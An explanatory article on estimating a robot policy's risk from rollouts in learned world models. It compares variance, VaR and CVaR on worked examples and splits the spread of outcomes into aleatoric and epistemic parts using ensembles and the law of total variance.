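# Estimating a policy's risk from the spread of rollouts in a learned world model

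## What is a learned world model, and how is a policy tried inside one?

A policy is a rule that chooses an agent's next action from what the agent observes. In robotics, the policy is now usually a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. A learned world model is a separate network that predicts what the environment will do next, given an action and what has happened so far. When the two are connected, the policy can act on the model's predictions instead of in the real environment, as many times as the available computing power allows.

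*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a world model, which is older than the name, to early reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) and to research on motor control, where a "forward model" estimates what a command will do to the body and its surroundings. By the paper's definition, a world model has to predict change over time, describe something in the outside world (images, object positions, contacts), and cover what would happen under different actions. A policy does not qualify because it outputs actions and no forecast, and a reward model does not because it only scores how good a situation is. Physics simulators are more similar, but engineers write their equations of motion and build each object by hand, whereas a learned world model gets its behaviour from recordings. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang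 and colleagues, 2026) notes that this difference matters for safety, because a physics simulator can come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while the validity of a learned model depends on its data and on how well it generalises.

A rollout is one simulated trial. The world model predicts an observation, then uses that prediction as input for the next one, until the task ends or time runs out. A reward function gives each step a number, and the sum over the trial is the return. Robot tasks often use a very simple reward function. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), every step has a reward of 0 except the last, which has a reward of 1 if the robot has done the task and 0 if it has not. The value of a policy is its expected return, which with this reward function is its probability of success.

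A rollout can run in open loop or in closed loop. In open loop, the world model predicts the results of a sequence of actions fixed in advance. In closed loop, the policy receives each predicted observation and chooses its next action in response. Either way, the model's early mistakes feed into its later predictions, but in closed loop they also change what the policy does. If a generated image shows a cup two centimetres too far left, the policy will reach for it there.

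Researchers use both open-loop and closed-loop tests. In the open-loop test of *RoboWorld* (2026), the model receives the first image of a real episode and all the actions the robot took, so researchers can compare the generated frames with the real recording. This is a convenient check on the model but a weaker check on a policy because, as *PiL-World* (2026) points out, a deployed policy works in closed loop. Closed-loop trials are harder to compare. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) start the real (or conventionally simulated) robot and the world model from matching conditions, but the policy then chooses its actions separately in each loop, so the two trials can diverge permanently after a small difference.

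### Why people want simulated trials

Researchers usually evaluate a robot policy by running it on a robot. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes the routine. A person normally puts the robot and the objects in a starting position, the policy runs for a fixed number of steps, and the person judges whether it succeeded and puts everything back for the next trial. For OpenVLA, a general-purpose policy that follows ordinary-language instructions, a full comparison with rival policies took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot set-ups at three institutions, and over 100 hours of human labour. Zhou and colleagues automated most of the routine, using a learned classifier to judge success and a second policy to reset the scene, and ran about 500 trials in 24 hours.

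Most studies run far fewer trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical number at 20 to 40, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives a range of 10 to 60 for robots that handle objects. Samples this small can easily miss uncommon failures. A policy that fails 4% of the time has about a 44% chance of completing 20 independent trials without a failure (0.96 to the power 20), and about a 20% chance of completing 40.

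Some tests on hardware can also endanger the robot and the people near it, as *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) points out. For example, to find out whether a robot would put plastic on a hot stove, someone has to stage the scene.

Physics simulators meet part of this need, and roboticists have relied on them for years. But according to *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), engineers must rebuild each real scene by hand and tune its lighting and surface properties, and the resulting simulation still models cloth and other soft objects poorly. A video world model can instead start from a photograph of the scene.

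### Three kinds of model, and where chance enters

Repeating a simulated trial is useful only if something differs between runs. Some of this variation can come from outside the world model, when the evaluator changes the starting scene or the policy picks its actions partly at random. How much variation the model adds depends on its design.

The simplest models predict a short list of numbers. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested one that simulates a four-legged walking robot. Its state consists of 45 numbers describing the robot's own body, read 50 times a second, and five predictors forecast the next reading. Several predictors that forecast the same thing form an ensemble. These five are branches of one network and share its trunk, but in other ensembles each member is a separate network. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful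 of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, get varied rollouts from an ensemble of five separate networks. They train each network on its own random resample of the same data, and each outputs a bell curve (a mean and a variance for every number in the state) instead of a single forecast. To simulate, they make many copies of the current state and assign each copy a network at random, either once for the whole rollout or again at every step. At each step, every copy moves to a new state drawn at random from its network's bell curve. If the networks output single forecasts instead, the copies can still separate, but only because the networks differ.

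Camera images contain far too many numbers for this treatment, so a second family of models first compresses each image into a learned code, the latent state, and makes its predictions there. The design that many later systems adopted comes from *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018). It splits the latent state in two. One part is a memory, which the model computes from the previous memory, the previous latent and the last action, with no randomness:

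h_t = f(h_{t−1}, s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The other part, s_t, is a random draw from a distribution that depends on h_t. The model keeps a memory because a purely random state tends to lose information over many steps, and the random part lets it predict several different futures. When real images are available, they correct the latent state. A rollout has no real images, so every new state comes from the model's own transition rule. *Biased Dreams* (2026) calls this a "prior rollout". Small differences between draws add up, and the sampled rollouts diverge over long horizons, as *ELVIS* (2026) notes.

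Some latent models have no random part. Frozen-feature models keep a pretrained image encoder unchanged and train only a small predictor on top of it. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied one of these on a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and they describe its predictor as deterministic by construction. The same images and actions always produce the same prediction, so repeating an open-loop rollout from the same starting image gives an identical result. To get any spread from the model itself, they had to train three separate predictors and compare them.

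The newest family generates video. A diffusion model learns by taking real videos, adding noise to them, and training a network to remove it. To make a new video, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up step by step. An action-conditioned version also takes in the recent camera images and the robot's planned actions, and these steer the cleaning so that the video shows what those actions would lead to. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, write the whole process as a function:

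o = f(ε, o_hist, a)

Here o is the predicted future, o_hist the recent observations, a the actions and ε the initial noise. The sampling method used here adds no randomness after the initial noise, so once the observations and actions are fixed, all the variation in the output comes from ε. This leaves a lot of room for variation, since ε has about a million dimensions in the driving model and about 50,000 in the robot-arm model.

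Seo and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that drops an open bag from high above a table. The contents may or may not spill, and different draws of noise can produce either video. They treat this as a strength, since the real outcome is uncertain too. But variation between rollouts can also be a defect. *World Models as Group Actions* (2026) shows pairs of rollouts from a baseline video model that have the same first image and identical actions. Every frame looks plausible, but the motion drifts apart, which the paper counts as a failure of robustness. Deciding whether such variation is a strength or a defect requires knowing whether the real outcome would have varied, and the videos alone don't show that.

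### A warehouse robot and 1,000 trials

Suppose a company has trained a policy for a warehouse robot that moves boxes from shelves to a conveyor belt. The company also has a world model trained on recordings from the warehouse. Before deploying the robot, it wants to know how often the policy will fail.

The evaluator first chooses the starting conditions, including which boxes are present, where they stand and how the light falls. Ideally, these match the mix of conditions the robot will meet at work. Badithela and colleagues define a policy's performance as an average over a stated distribution of environments. Without that distribution, a "success rate" has no clear meaning. The company draws 1,000 starting scenes.

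Next it runs the policy from each scene in closed loop. The policy usually proposes a short sequence of actions, and the model generates the matching frames before the policy proposes more. Quevedo and colleagues work in these blocks because a task may take hundreds of steps, and errors accumulate quickly when the model predicts one frame at a time.

After a rollout finishes, someone or something has to score it. A physics simulator records where each object ended up, but a generated video contains only pixels, so a person or another model has to judge whether the robot succeeded. Quevedo and colleagues give GPT-4o, a model that takes images and text, a selection of frames and a description of the task, and ask it for that judgment. Under the rubric in *RoboWorld*, a rollout also counts as a failure if the world model breaks down while the robot is not yet approaching the object, so the failure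 count may include some failures caused by the world model rather than the policy.

In the company's case, 960 rollouts succeed and 40 fail, so the average return is 0.96 and the estimated failure probability is 40/1,000, or 4%. The evaluator could also report the spread, which is how much the sampled outcomes differ from one another, using the variance, the standard deviation or some other statistic. Risk is the chance and size of bad outcomes once the robot is at work, and none of these figures is yet a measure of it. For example, a 0-or-1 score gives 0 both to a box left on the shelf and to a box dropped on somebody's foot, so it doesn't show how bad each failure is.

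Finally, the company decides whether to deploy the policy. It may accept a 4% failure rate if the typical failure is a box left in place, but refuse if it is a falling box. How much the company should trust the 4% estimate is a separate question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who call this use of a world model "model-mediated evaluation", say the value of the evidence depends on whether the model is sufficiently independent of the policy under test and whether the simulated conditions cover those in which the policy will operate. For example, a thousand rollouts on dry floors give little evidence about how the policy will perform on wet floors.

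### Two questions about the same 40 failures

The company might use its 1,000 outcomes to estimate how much results will vary in the warehouse. Perhaps one box in 25 has a loose flap that no camera can detect, and the gripper drops it. A faithful world model would then produce some rollouts in which the box falls, and the mix of successes and failures would reflect how results vary in the warehouse. This variation is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the environment that more data would not remove.

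Or it might want to know how far to trust the model. The recordings may contain very few heavy boxes, so the model's predictions for them vary widely. The same 40 failures would then be due to a gap in the training set. Uncertainty that comes from too little data is called epistemic uncertainty, and more recordings could reduce it.

A count of 40 in 1,000 could reflect the variability of the world, which would call for a better gripper, or the limits of the model, which would call for more data or some real trials. Some models provide a separate figure for each. The code for the walking robot that Singh examined computes two numbers at every step. The average of the standard deviations that five predictors give for their own forecasts is meant to measure the variability of the world, and the standard deviation between their five mean forecasts is meant to measure the limits of the model.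 A single video model with a pass-or-fail judge at the end provides only the count.

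## If the world model were perfect, would variance measure risk?

Suppose the company's world model has no gaps, so that its rollouts vary exactly as real trials would. All of the spread is then aleatoric, and the evaluator only has to choose a statistic. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, make the same assumption about their simulator and treat it as a random number generator. Each rollout of a policy draws one number from a fixed distribution. (Their number is a cost, which is a return with its sign reversed.)

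We can compare the statistics on two invented policies. Policy A returns 10 in half of its trials and 0 in the other half, so its mean return is 5. Policy B returns −45 once in 1,000 trials and 5 in the rest, so its mean return is 4.95. In the warehouse, A might be a robot that either clears a shelf or gives up on it, and B might be a robot that works steadily but very occasionally drops a box on someone.

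### What each statistic measures

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. With X for the return and μ for its mean,

σ² = E[(X − μ)²]

and the standard deviation, σ, is the square root of that. Every return of A lies 5 away from the mean, which gives a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. B usually lands 0.05 above its mean and once in 1,000 trials lands 49.95 below it. Its variance is 0.999 × 0.05² + 0.001 × 49.95², or about 2.5, and its standard deviation is about 1.58. By variance, A is ten times as risky as B, although only B can cause the disaster. Squaring gives the disaster a weight of almost 2,500, but its probability then divides that weight by 1,000.

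Variance also penalises returns above the mean as much as those below it, as *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Downside semivariance, E[min(X − μ, 0)²], counts only the returns below the mean. Using it doesn't change the ranking here, since A scores 12.5 and B still scores about 2.5.

Other statistics describe only the bad end of the distribution. Value at risk (VaR) at the 5% level is the return at the boundary of the worst 5% of trials, or formally the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) is at least 5%. It is 0 for A and 5 for B. It would still be 5 for B if the disaster cost 45 million, because nothing beyond the boundary affects it. CVaR averages the returns in the worst fraction α:

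CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u du

In 1,000 typical trials of B, the worst 50 returns are one of −45 and 49 of 5, so B's CVaR at 5% is their average, 4.

Failure probability is the chance of a return below a threshold, which the evaluator has to set. The worst case is the lowest possible return. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) consider the worst case too cautious for most purposes, since a self-driving car that had to rule out every crash would never leave the garage.

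| Statistic | Policy A | Policy B | Riskier policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 25 | 2.5 | A |
| Downside semivariance | 12.5 | 2.5 | A |
| VaR, worst 5% | 0 | 5 | A |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0 | 4 | A |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0 | 0 | equal |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 0 | −45 | B |
| Chance of a return below 0 | 0 | 0.1% | B |
| Chance of a return of 0 or less | 50% | 0.1% | A |
| Worst case | 0 | −45 | B |

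CVaR ranks B as riskier only if the chosen fraction is smaller than 1%. At 5%, it averages the disaster with 49 ordinary trials, which reduces the disaster's effect. The ranking by failure probability also depends on whether a return of exactly 0 counts as a failure. The company therefore has to decide which outcomes it wants to avoid before choosing a statistic. If it mainly wants to avoid injuring someone, variance ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

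### How variance limits the chance of a disaster

Variance does put an upper limit on the chance of a very bad return. Cantelli's inequality, from 1928, holds for every distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and for every k above 0:

P(X ≤ μ − k) ≤ σ² / (σ² + k²)

*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives a short proof. Let Z = (μ − X)/σ be the shortfall in standard deviations, and let v = k/σ. Whenever Z is at least v, (1 + vZ)/(1 + v²) is at least 1, and so is its square. The probability that Z is at least v therefore cannot exceed the average of that square. Because Z has mean 0 and variance 1, the average is 1/(1 + v²), or σ²/(σ² + k²).

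A return of −45 is 50 below A's mean, so by the inequality its probability is at most 25/(25 + 2,500), or about 1%. The true probability is 0. For B, the same return is 49.95 below the mean, and the limit is exactly 0.1%. That is also the true probability, so no policy with B's mean and variance could be more likely to return −45 or less. Ion and colleagues show that only one distribution, with two possible values, reaches the limit, and B's returns have that distribution.

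The limit becomes tighter if the evaluator knows something about the shape of the distribution. For a symmetric distribution, the limit is 1/(2v²), which halves A's figure to 0.5%. The limit can still be very loose. A normally distributed return falls at least three standard deviations below its mean about 0.13% of the time, whereas Cantelli's inequality allows 10%.

A small enough variance can therefore reassure the company. If a policy has a mean of 5 and a variance of at most 0.25, its chance of returning −45 is below 1 in 10,000, whatever the distribution looks like. But a large variance is not evidence that a disaster is possible, and the policy with the higher limit may not have the higher actual chance of one.

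### When variance gives the right order

Variance orders policies correctly when their returns have the same mean and the same shape, meaning each return can be written as μ + σZ, where Z has the same distribution for every policy. VaR and CVaR are then each μ minus a fixed multiple of σ, so a policy with a smaller σ does better on both. For normal distributions, the multiples at the 5% level are about 1.64 for VaR and 2.06 for CVaR. With a mean of 5, a policy with a standard deviation of 1 averages about 2.9 in its worst 5% of trials, and one with a standard deviation of 2 averages about 0.9.

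Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove a version of this for investments. If losses are normally distributed and the required average return limits the choice, minimising variance, VaR or CVaR selects the same portfolio.

*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) uses a task of this kind to check whether learned return distributions measure risk correctly. At each step of a corridor, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a coin flip that pays 0.5 plus or minus a stake. Both options have the same mean, and a larger stake only moves the coin flip's two outcomes further from it, so the option with the larger variance is the riskier one.

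Variance alone can mislead when two policies have different mean returns, even if their return distributions have the same shape. A policy that always returns 1 has no variance, but hardly anyone would call it safer than one whose returns range from 8 to 12.

With 0-or-1 scores, the variance adds no information beyond the success rate. If a policy succeeds with probability p, the variance of its return is p(1 − p). The warehouse robot succeeds in 96% of its trials, so its variance is 0.96 × 0.04, or 0.0384. A robot that failed 96% of its trials would have the same variance, and one that always failed would have zero variance. Among policies that fail less than half the time, ranking by variance is the same as ranking by failure rate.

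### Variance over a sequence of decisions

*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the practice of weighing mean against variance to Markowitz's 1952 work on portfolios, in which the investor decides once. A robot decides many times in a trial, and the standard mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action.

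In 1982, Sobel derived the variance of the return for a fixed policy in such a process. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, extend Sobel's equations to tasks that end. Let J(x) be the mean of the return still to come from state x, and M(x) the mean of its square. With r(x) for the reward in state x and P(y|x) for the probability of moving from x to y,

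J(x) = r(x) + Σ P(y|x) J(y)

M(x) = r(x)² + 2r(x) Σ P(y|x) J(y) + Σ P(y|x) M(y)

where the sums run over the possible next states y. The equation for M comes from squaring "reward now plus return later", and the variance is M(x) − J(x)². Tamar and colleagues estimate J and M from simulated trajectories, so the same rollouts that give a policy's average return also give its variance from each state.

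Finding the best policy under a limit on variance is much harder. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method for it would also give efficient methods for a large family of problems for which none is known. Their proof starts from the puzzle of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. They build a process that ends immediately with a return of 0 in half of all trials. In the other half, the agent goes through the list and chooses whether to gain or lose each number. The return has zero variance only if the gains and losses cancel, so finding a policy with zero variance would solve the puzzle.

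Mannor and Tsitsiklis also warn that an agent that has been lucky early may deliberately seek losses later to keep the variance small. In one of their examples, the agent takes a gamble that yields a reward of 0 or 1, and can then accept or decline a further reward of 1. The best policy with zero variance accepts the second reward only if the gamble yielded 0, so its total is always 1. A policy that always accepts the second reward ends with 1 or 2, so it never does worse.

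### The case for CVaR

Examples like this led researchers in finance to ask what any sensible measure of risk must satisfy. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties and called a measure with all of them coherent. Majumdar and Pavone apply the properties to robots by imagining an agency that demands a deposit to cover whatever costs a robot may cause:

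- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of $100 raises the deposit by $100.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

A deposit equal to the mean cost plus the variance violates monotonicity. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 under four equally likely disturbances, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances. The first never costs more than the second, so monotonicity requires that its deposit be no larger. But its deposit is 3.75 and the second's is about 3.44, because raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 reduces the variance by more than it raises the mean.

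VaR violates subadditivity. Suppose each of two robots has an independent 4% chance of causing $100 of damage. If VaR at the 5% level sets the deposit, each robot needs $0. Together they have a 7.8% chance of causing some damage, so the joint deposit is $100. With CVaR at the same level, each robot needs $80 and the pair needs about $103, which is less than the $160 sum of their separate deposits.

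CVaR has all four properties, and it is also practical to compute. The evaluator can sort the rollouts and average the worst ones. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that does not require locating the boundary of the tail first. For a loss L (a return with its sign reversed),

CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/α }

For policy B at 5%, the minimum is at t = −5 and equals −5 + 0.05/0.05 = −4, which is a return of 4, as before. Their original derivation assumed that losses vary continuously. The later *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* covers distributions that jump from one value to another, as A's and B's do. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

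Requiring coherence does not settle which fraction to use. CVaR is coherent at both 5% and 0.1%, but A and B rank in opposite orders at the two levels. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt that subadditivity makes sense for some low-level control tasks. A humanoid robot might be penalized separately for leaning and for looking away from a target, but it cannot perform the two parts of the task separately, so it is unclear what a separate deposit for each part would mean.

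### The case for variance

Variance can be computed without choosing a failure threshold or a tail fraction, which helps when nobody yet knows what failure will look like. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) reports that practitioners in manufacturing and process control prefer variance when they want a single, interpretable risk parameter, because engineers already think in terms of process variability. Consistency can also be a goal in its own right, as in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's example of a machine that deposits material on a surface, where the manufacturer wants every component to come out alike.

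Variance is also easy to estimate because every rollout contributes to it, whereas CVaR at 5% averages only the worst 50 of 1,000 returns. This advantage is smallest for policies like B, because a batch of 1,000 rollouts has about a 37% chance of containing no disaster, and the sample variance is then zero.

Variance can be most useful as a prompt to investigate. An evaluator who saw A's standard deviation of 5 would ask why half the trials return 0. The cause might be a small difference in lighting or in the position of a box, and the company could perhaps fix it. Computing the variance separately for each starting scene would show where the policy is most sensitive to such differences, even before anyone decides which outcomes count as failures.

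## What makes the sampled outcomes differ?

Rollouts from a perfect world model would vary only as real trials do. Rollouts from a learned model also vary because the model was trained on limited data and because of the sampling method chosen. The evaluator therefore has to find out where the spread comes from before treating it as evidence about risk.

Sampled outcomes can differ because the rollouts start from different scenes or because the policy acts randomly. Both sources are easy to remove by starting every rollout from the same scene and using a deterministic policy. Any spread that remains comes from the world model.

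Some of the spread may imitate real randomness, such as small differences in how the gripper's pads take hold. Some may come from hidden variables, such as the loose flap that no camera shows. A model that learns from camera images can at best reproduce the mix of outcomes, so starting from the same picture, the gripper lifts the box in some rollouts and drops it in others. Gaps in the recordings also produce spread, because models trained on slightly different samples of the data fill the gaps differently.

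The sampler's settings also affect how much outcomes differ. Many models have a temperature, which widens or narrows the distribution from which they draw each prediction. Suppose a model predicts how far off-centre the gripper will grasp a box, using a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the box falls if the grasp is more than 2 cm off. The box then falls in about 4.6% of rollouts. Halving the standard deviation reduces this to 0.006%, and doubling it raises it to 32%, although nothing about the warehouse or the recordings has changed. Ha and Schmidhuber varied a similar temperature in a 2018 video game experiment, but an evaluator who wants a risk estimate should choose the setting at which the spread of rollouts matches that of repeated real trials.

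A single list of outcomes cannot separate these causes. If the evaluator has several models, however, some of the effect of ignorance becomes visible.

### The law of total variance

Suppose that several models all fit the recordings about equally well. The evaluator picks one at random and runs a rollout in it. With X for the return and m for the chosen model, the law of total variance states that

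Var(X) = E_m[Var(X | m)] + Var_m(E[X | m])

The within-model part, E_m[Var(X | m)], is the average of the models' individual variances. The between-model part, Var_m(E[X | m]), is the variance of their mean returns. These add up to the total variance because each rollout's difference from the overall mean is its difference from its own model's mean plus that model's difference from the overall mean. Squaring this sum and averaging over all rollouts gives the two parts plus a cross term, which is zero because the differences from each model's mean cancel out within that model.

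In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) used this law to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in a learned model. The model was a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a fixed value for each, so every draw of the weights gives another plausible model. The network also receives a random extra input that stands in for unmeasured features. They count variation from this input and from added noise as aleatoric, and variation from the weights as epistemic.

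They tested the separation on a curve whose noise varied along its length. The 750 data points lay in three clusters with few points in between. The epistemic part was largest in the gaps, where more data would help most, but the total uncertainty did not show where the gaps were.

Depeweg and colleagues compute the two parts for a policy by nested sampling. They draw the weights M times and run N rollouts with each draw, redrawing only the extra input and the noise between rollouts. The costs at a given time step form a table with M rows and N columns. The average of the variances within each row estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of the row averages estimates the epistemic part. The same procedure works for the return of a whole trial. It also works for an ensemble, with each member supplying one row.

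### Five models with 200 rollouts each

Suppose the warehouse company's 1,000 rollouts came from an ensemble of five models, each of which ran the policy from the same 200 starting scenes. (With different scenes for each model, luck in the choice of scenes could look like disagreement.) Scoring a failure as 0 and a success as 1 gives these results:

| Model | Failures | Failure rate | Variance within the model |
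|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1% | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 4 | 2% | 0.0196 |
| 3 | 2 | 1% | 0.0099 |
| 4 | 4 | 2% | 0.0196 |
| 5 | 28 | 14% | 0.1204 |
| All five | 40 | 4% | 0.0359 (average) |

The five failure rates lie 3, 2, 3, 2 and 10 percentage points from the pooled rate of 4%. The average of the squared distances is (0.0009 + 0.0004 + 0.0009 + 0.0004 + 0.01)/5, or 0.0025. Adding the variance within the models, 0.0359, gives the total variance of 0.0384.

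That total would have been the same if every model had failed in 4% of its rollouts. The variance of pass-or-fail outcomes depends only on the pooled failure rate, so a pooled list of 960 successes and 40 failures doesn't show the disagreement between models. The evaluator can detect it only by keeping each model's results separate.

The between-model part matters even though it is less than 7% of the total variance. Its square root is about 5 percentage points, which is more than the pooled failure rate of 4%. That pooled rate doesn't match the rate in any single model, because the failure rate averages about 1.5% across four of the models and is 14% in the fifth. These figures don't show which model is right. The fifth may have learned badly, or it may be the only one whose resample of the data included enough recordings of heavy boxes slipping. Watching its 28 failures would be a good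 first step toward finding out.

Chance also produces some differences between models. If all five models had a true failure rate of 4%, batches of 200 independent rollouts would give a between-model part of the variance of about 0.00015 on average, far below the observed 0.0025. With only five rollouts per model, it would be about 0.006, large enough to hide real disagreement between the models. Nested sampling therefore needs a fair number of rollouts from each model.

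This can take a lot of computation. In *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2020) instead compute how much the models disagree at each step and add up the results along a trajectory. This gives an upper bound on the between-model variance of the expected return, but the proof assumes that the models' errors in different states are independent. An error about friction would violate that assumption, because it affects every state in which something slides.

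### Keeping one model or redrawing it at each step

The use of ensembles for this purpose draws heavily on PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), the five-network method of Chua and colleagues. Each network's bell curve captures aleatoric uncertainty, which is all a single such network can capture, and the disagreement between networks captures epistemic uncertainty.

Chua and colleagues call the version in which each copy of the state keeps its network TS∞, and the version that redraws the network at every step TS1. They point out that TS∞ lets the evaluator separate the two variances by grouping the copies by network and applying the law of total variance. TS∞ also matches the environment better, because the environment's dynamics, though unknown, stay the same from step to step.

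An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. A box on a conveyor moves sideways at random, with a standard deviation of 1 mm per step. Five models reproduce this randomness correctly, but each adds a constant drift of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 mm per step. After 100 steps, the variance of the real box's position is 100 mm². If each rollout uses one model throughout, the variance within each model is also 100 mm². The models' mean positions range from −200 to 200 mm, which adds a between-model variance of 20,000 mm². The evaluator therefore estimates the randomness correctly and sees that the models disagree badly.

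If each step uses a new model, the drifts mostly cancel, and the total variance is 100 × (1 + 2), or 300 mm². Every rollout has used all five models, so the evaluator can no longer group the rollouts by model. The evaluator would then overstate the randomness of the environment threefold and miss that the box could end up 200 mm from where it should be.

Redrawing is nevertheless common. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) report that most recent methods of this type use trajectory sampling, which they describe in the form that redraws the model at every step. They show that the resulting rollouts vary more than the real system. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), they illustrate this with an ensemble trained on a one-dimensional random walk. Their alternative, Infoprop, merges the members' bell curves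 into one estimate of the environment, giving more weight to members that predict less noise, and removes the differences between members as interference. The corrected rollouts follow the random walk closely, but the method assumes that the ensemble has no substantial bias where it is used.

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, separate the two parts while still mixing the models. They average the variances that the networks output along the mixed rollouts, and measure disagreement along additional rollouts that follow each network's mean forecast. This separates the two parts for the state at each step, but it doesn't give a failure rate for each model.

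Chua and colleagues found that the type of model affected performance on control tasks more than the method of running rollouts. But their goal was to find good actions. An evaluator who wants to know where the spread comes from has more reason to use the same model throughout each rollout.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) still uses the basic design. It trains five prediction heads on separate resamples of the data and takes the variance across their mean forecasts as epistemic uncertainty. It also tests Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation. This method runs one network ten times with random parts switched off and measures how much the forecasts differ.

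### The split depends on what the model can observe

The loose flap is specific to one box, but its effects end up in the within-model part because none of the five models can detect it from its inputs. More generally, Khan and Šiljak state that a quantity a model cannot identify from its inputs behaves like irreducible noise, even if it would be reducible in principle.

In the block-pushing task, unfamiliar actions are identifiable because the model receives the actions as inputs. Changed friction is identifiable only from how the block moves over several frames, and a sudden shove is not identifiable until it appears in a frame. The simulator is deterministic in every case, so none of this is randomness in the usual sense.

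A different sensor can therefore move uncertainty from one part to the other. Suppose the company adds a camera below the shelf that shows the flaps. A model with this camera could predict which boxes will fall, and the variance for any given box would drop to almost zero. But the model would first have to learn what a flap does, and only one recording in 25 contains a flap. For a while, models trained on different samples might disagree more than before. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer scientific model can likewise turn apparent noise into structured variation by tracking more hidden quantities.

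Some researchers conclude that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" do more harm than good. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two words cover too many different ideas, and proposes starting from the decision at hand and its loss. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) keeps the terms but holds that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as data, computation or model capacity. The second proposal is easy for an evaluator to follow. The company can check the claim that "more recordings from these cameras would not reduce this uncertainty", while calling the uncertainty "aleatoric" doesn't specify what would reduce it.

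### What each part means for the decision

More recordings of the same kind can reduce only the part of the risk that comes from differences between the models. If most of the risk comes from variation within each model, the company can fit a better gripper, slow the robot down, add a sensor or accept the failures.

Vlastelica and colleagues illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a maze in which an agent can cross a pit of lava by three bridges. The longest has walls. A shorter one has none, so it is dangerous for an unskilled agent. The shortest is exposed to strong, random gusts. Practice helps with the bridge that has no walls, but it cannot make the gusts predictable. The team's planner therefore adds a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty and a bonus for epistemic uncertainty. The bonus leads the agent to try unfamiliar situations and learn from them.

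The bonus makes sense while an agent is learning, but a company about to deploy a robot should count ignorance as a risk. Vlastelica and colleagues separately penalise any plan whose predicted chance of entering a forbidden state is too high, whichever kind of uncertainty causes it.

Over many trials, the between-model part can matter far more than its share of the variance suggests. Random failures average out, while an error about the failure rate affects every box. Suppose one of the five models is correct, each with equal probability, and the robot moves 10,000 boxes whose outcomes are independent given the model. The variance of the observed failure rate is then

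0.0359/10,000 + 0.0025

For the failure rate over 10,000 boxes, the within-model part contributes a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points and the between-model part contributes about 5, so nearly all of the variance is between models. For a single box, over 90% of the variance is within models.

The best penalty for each part depends on the task. Depeweg and colleagues gave the two parts separate weights when training policies, then measured the cost and the gap between predicted and actual cost. In a simulated industrial plant, penalising only the epistemic part gave the best trade-off. In a wind turbine simulator, a heavy penalty on the aleatoric part worked best, which steered the policies away from conditions where turbulence has a large effect.

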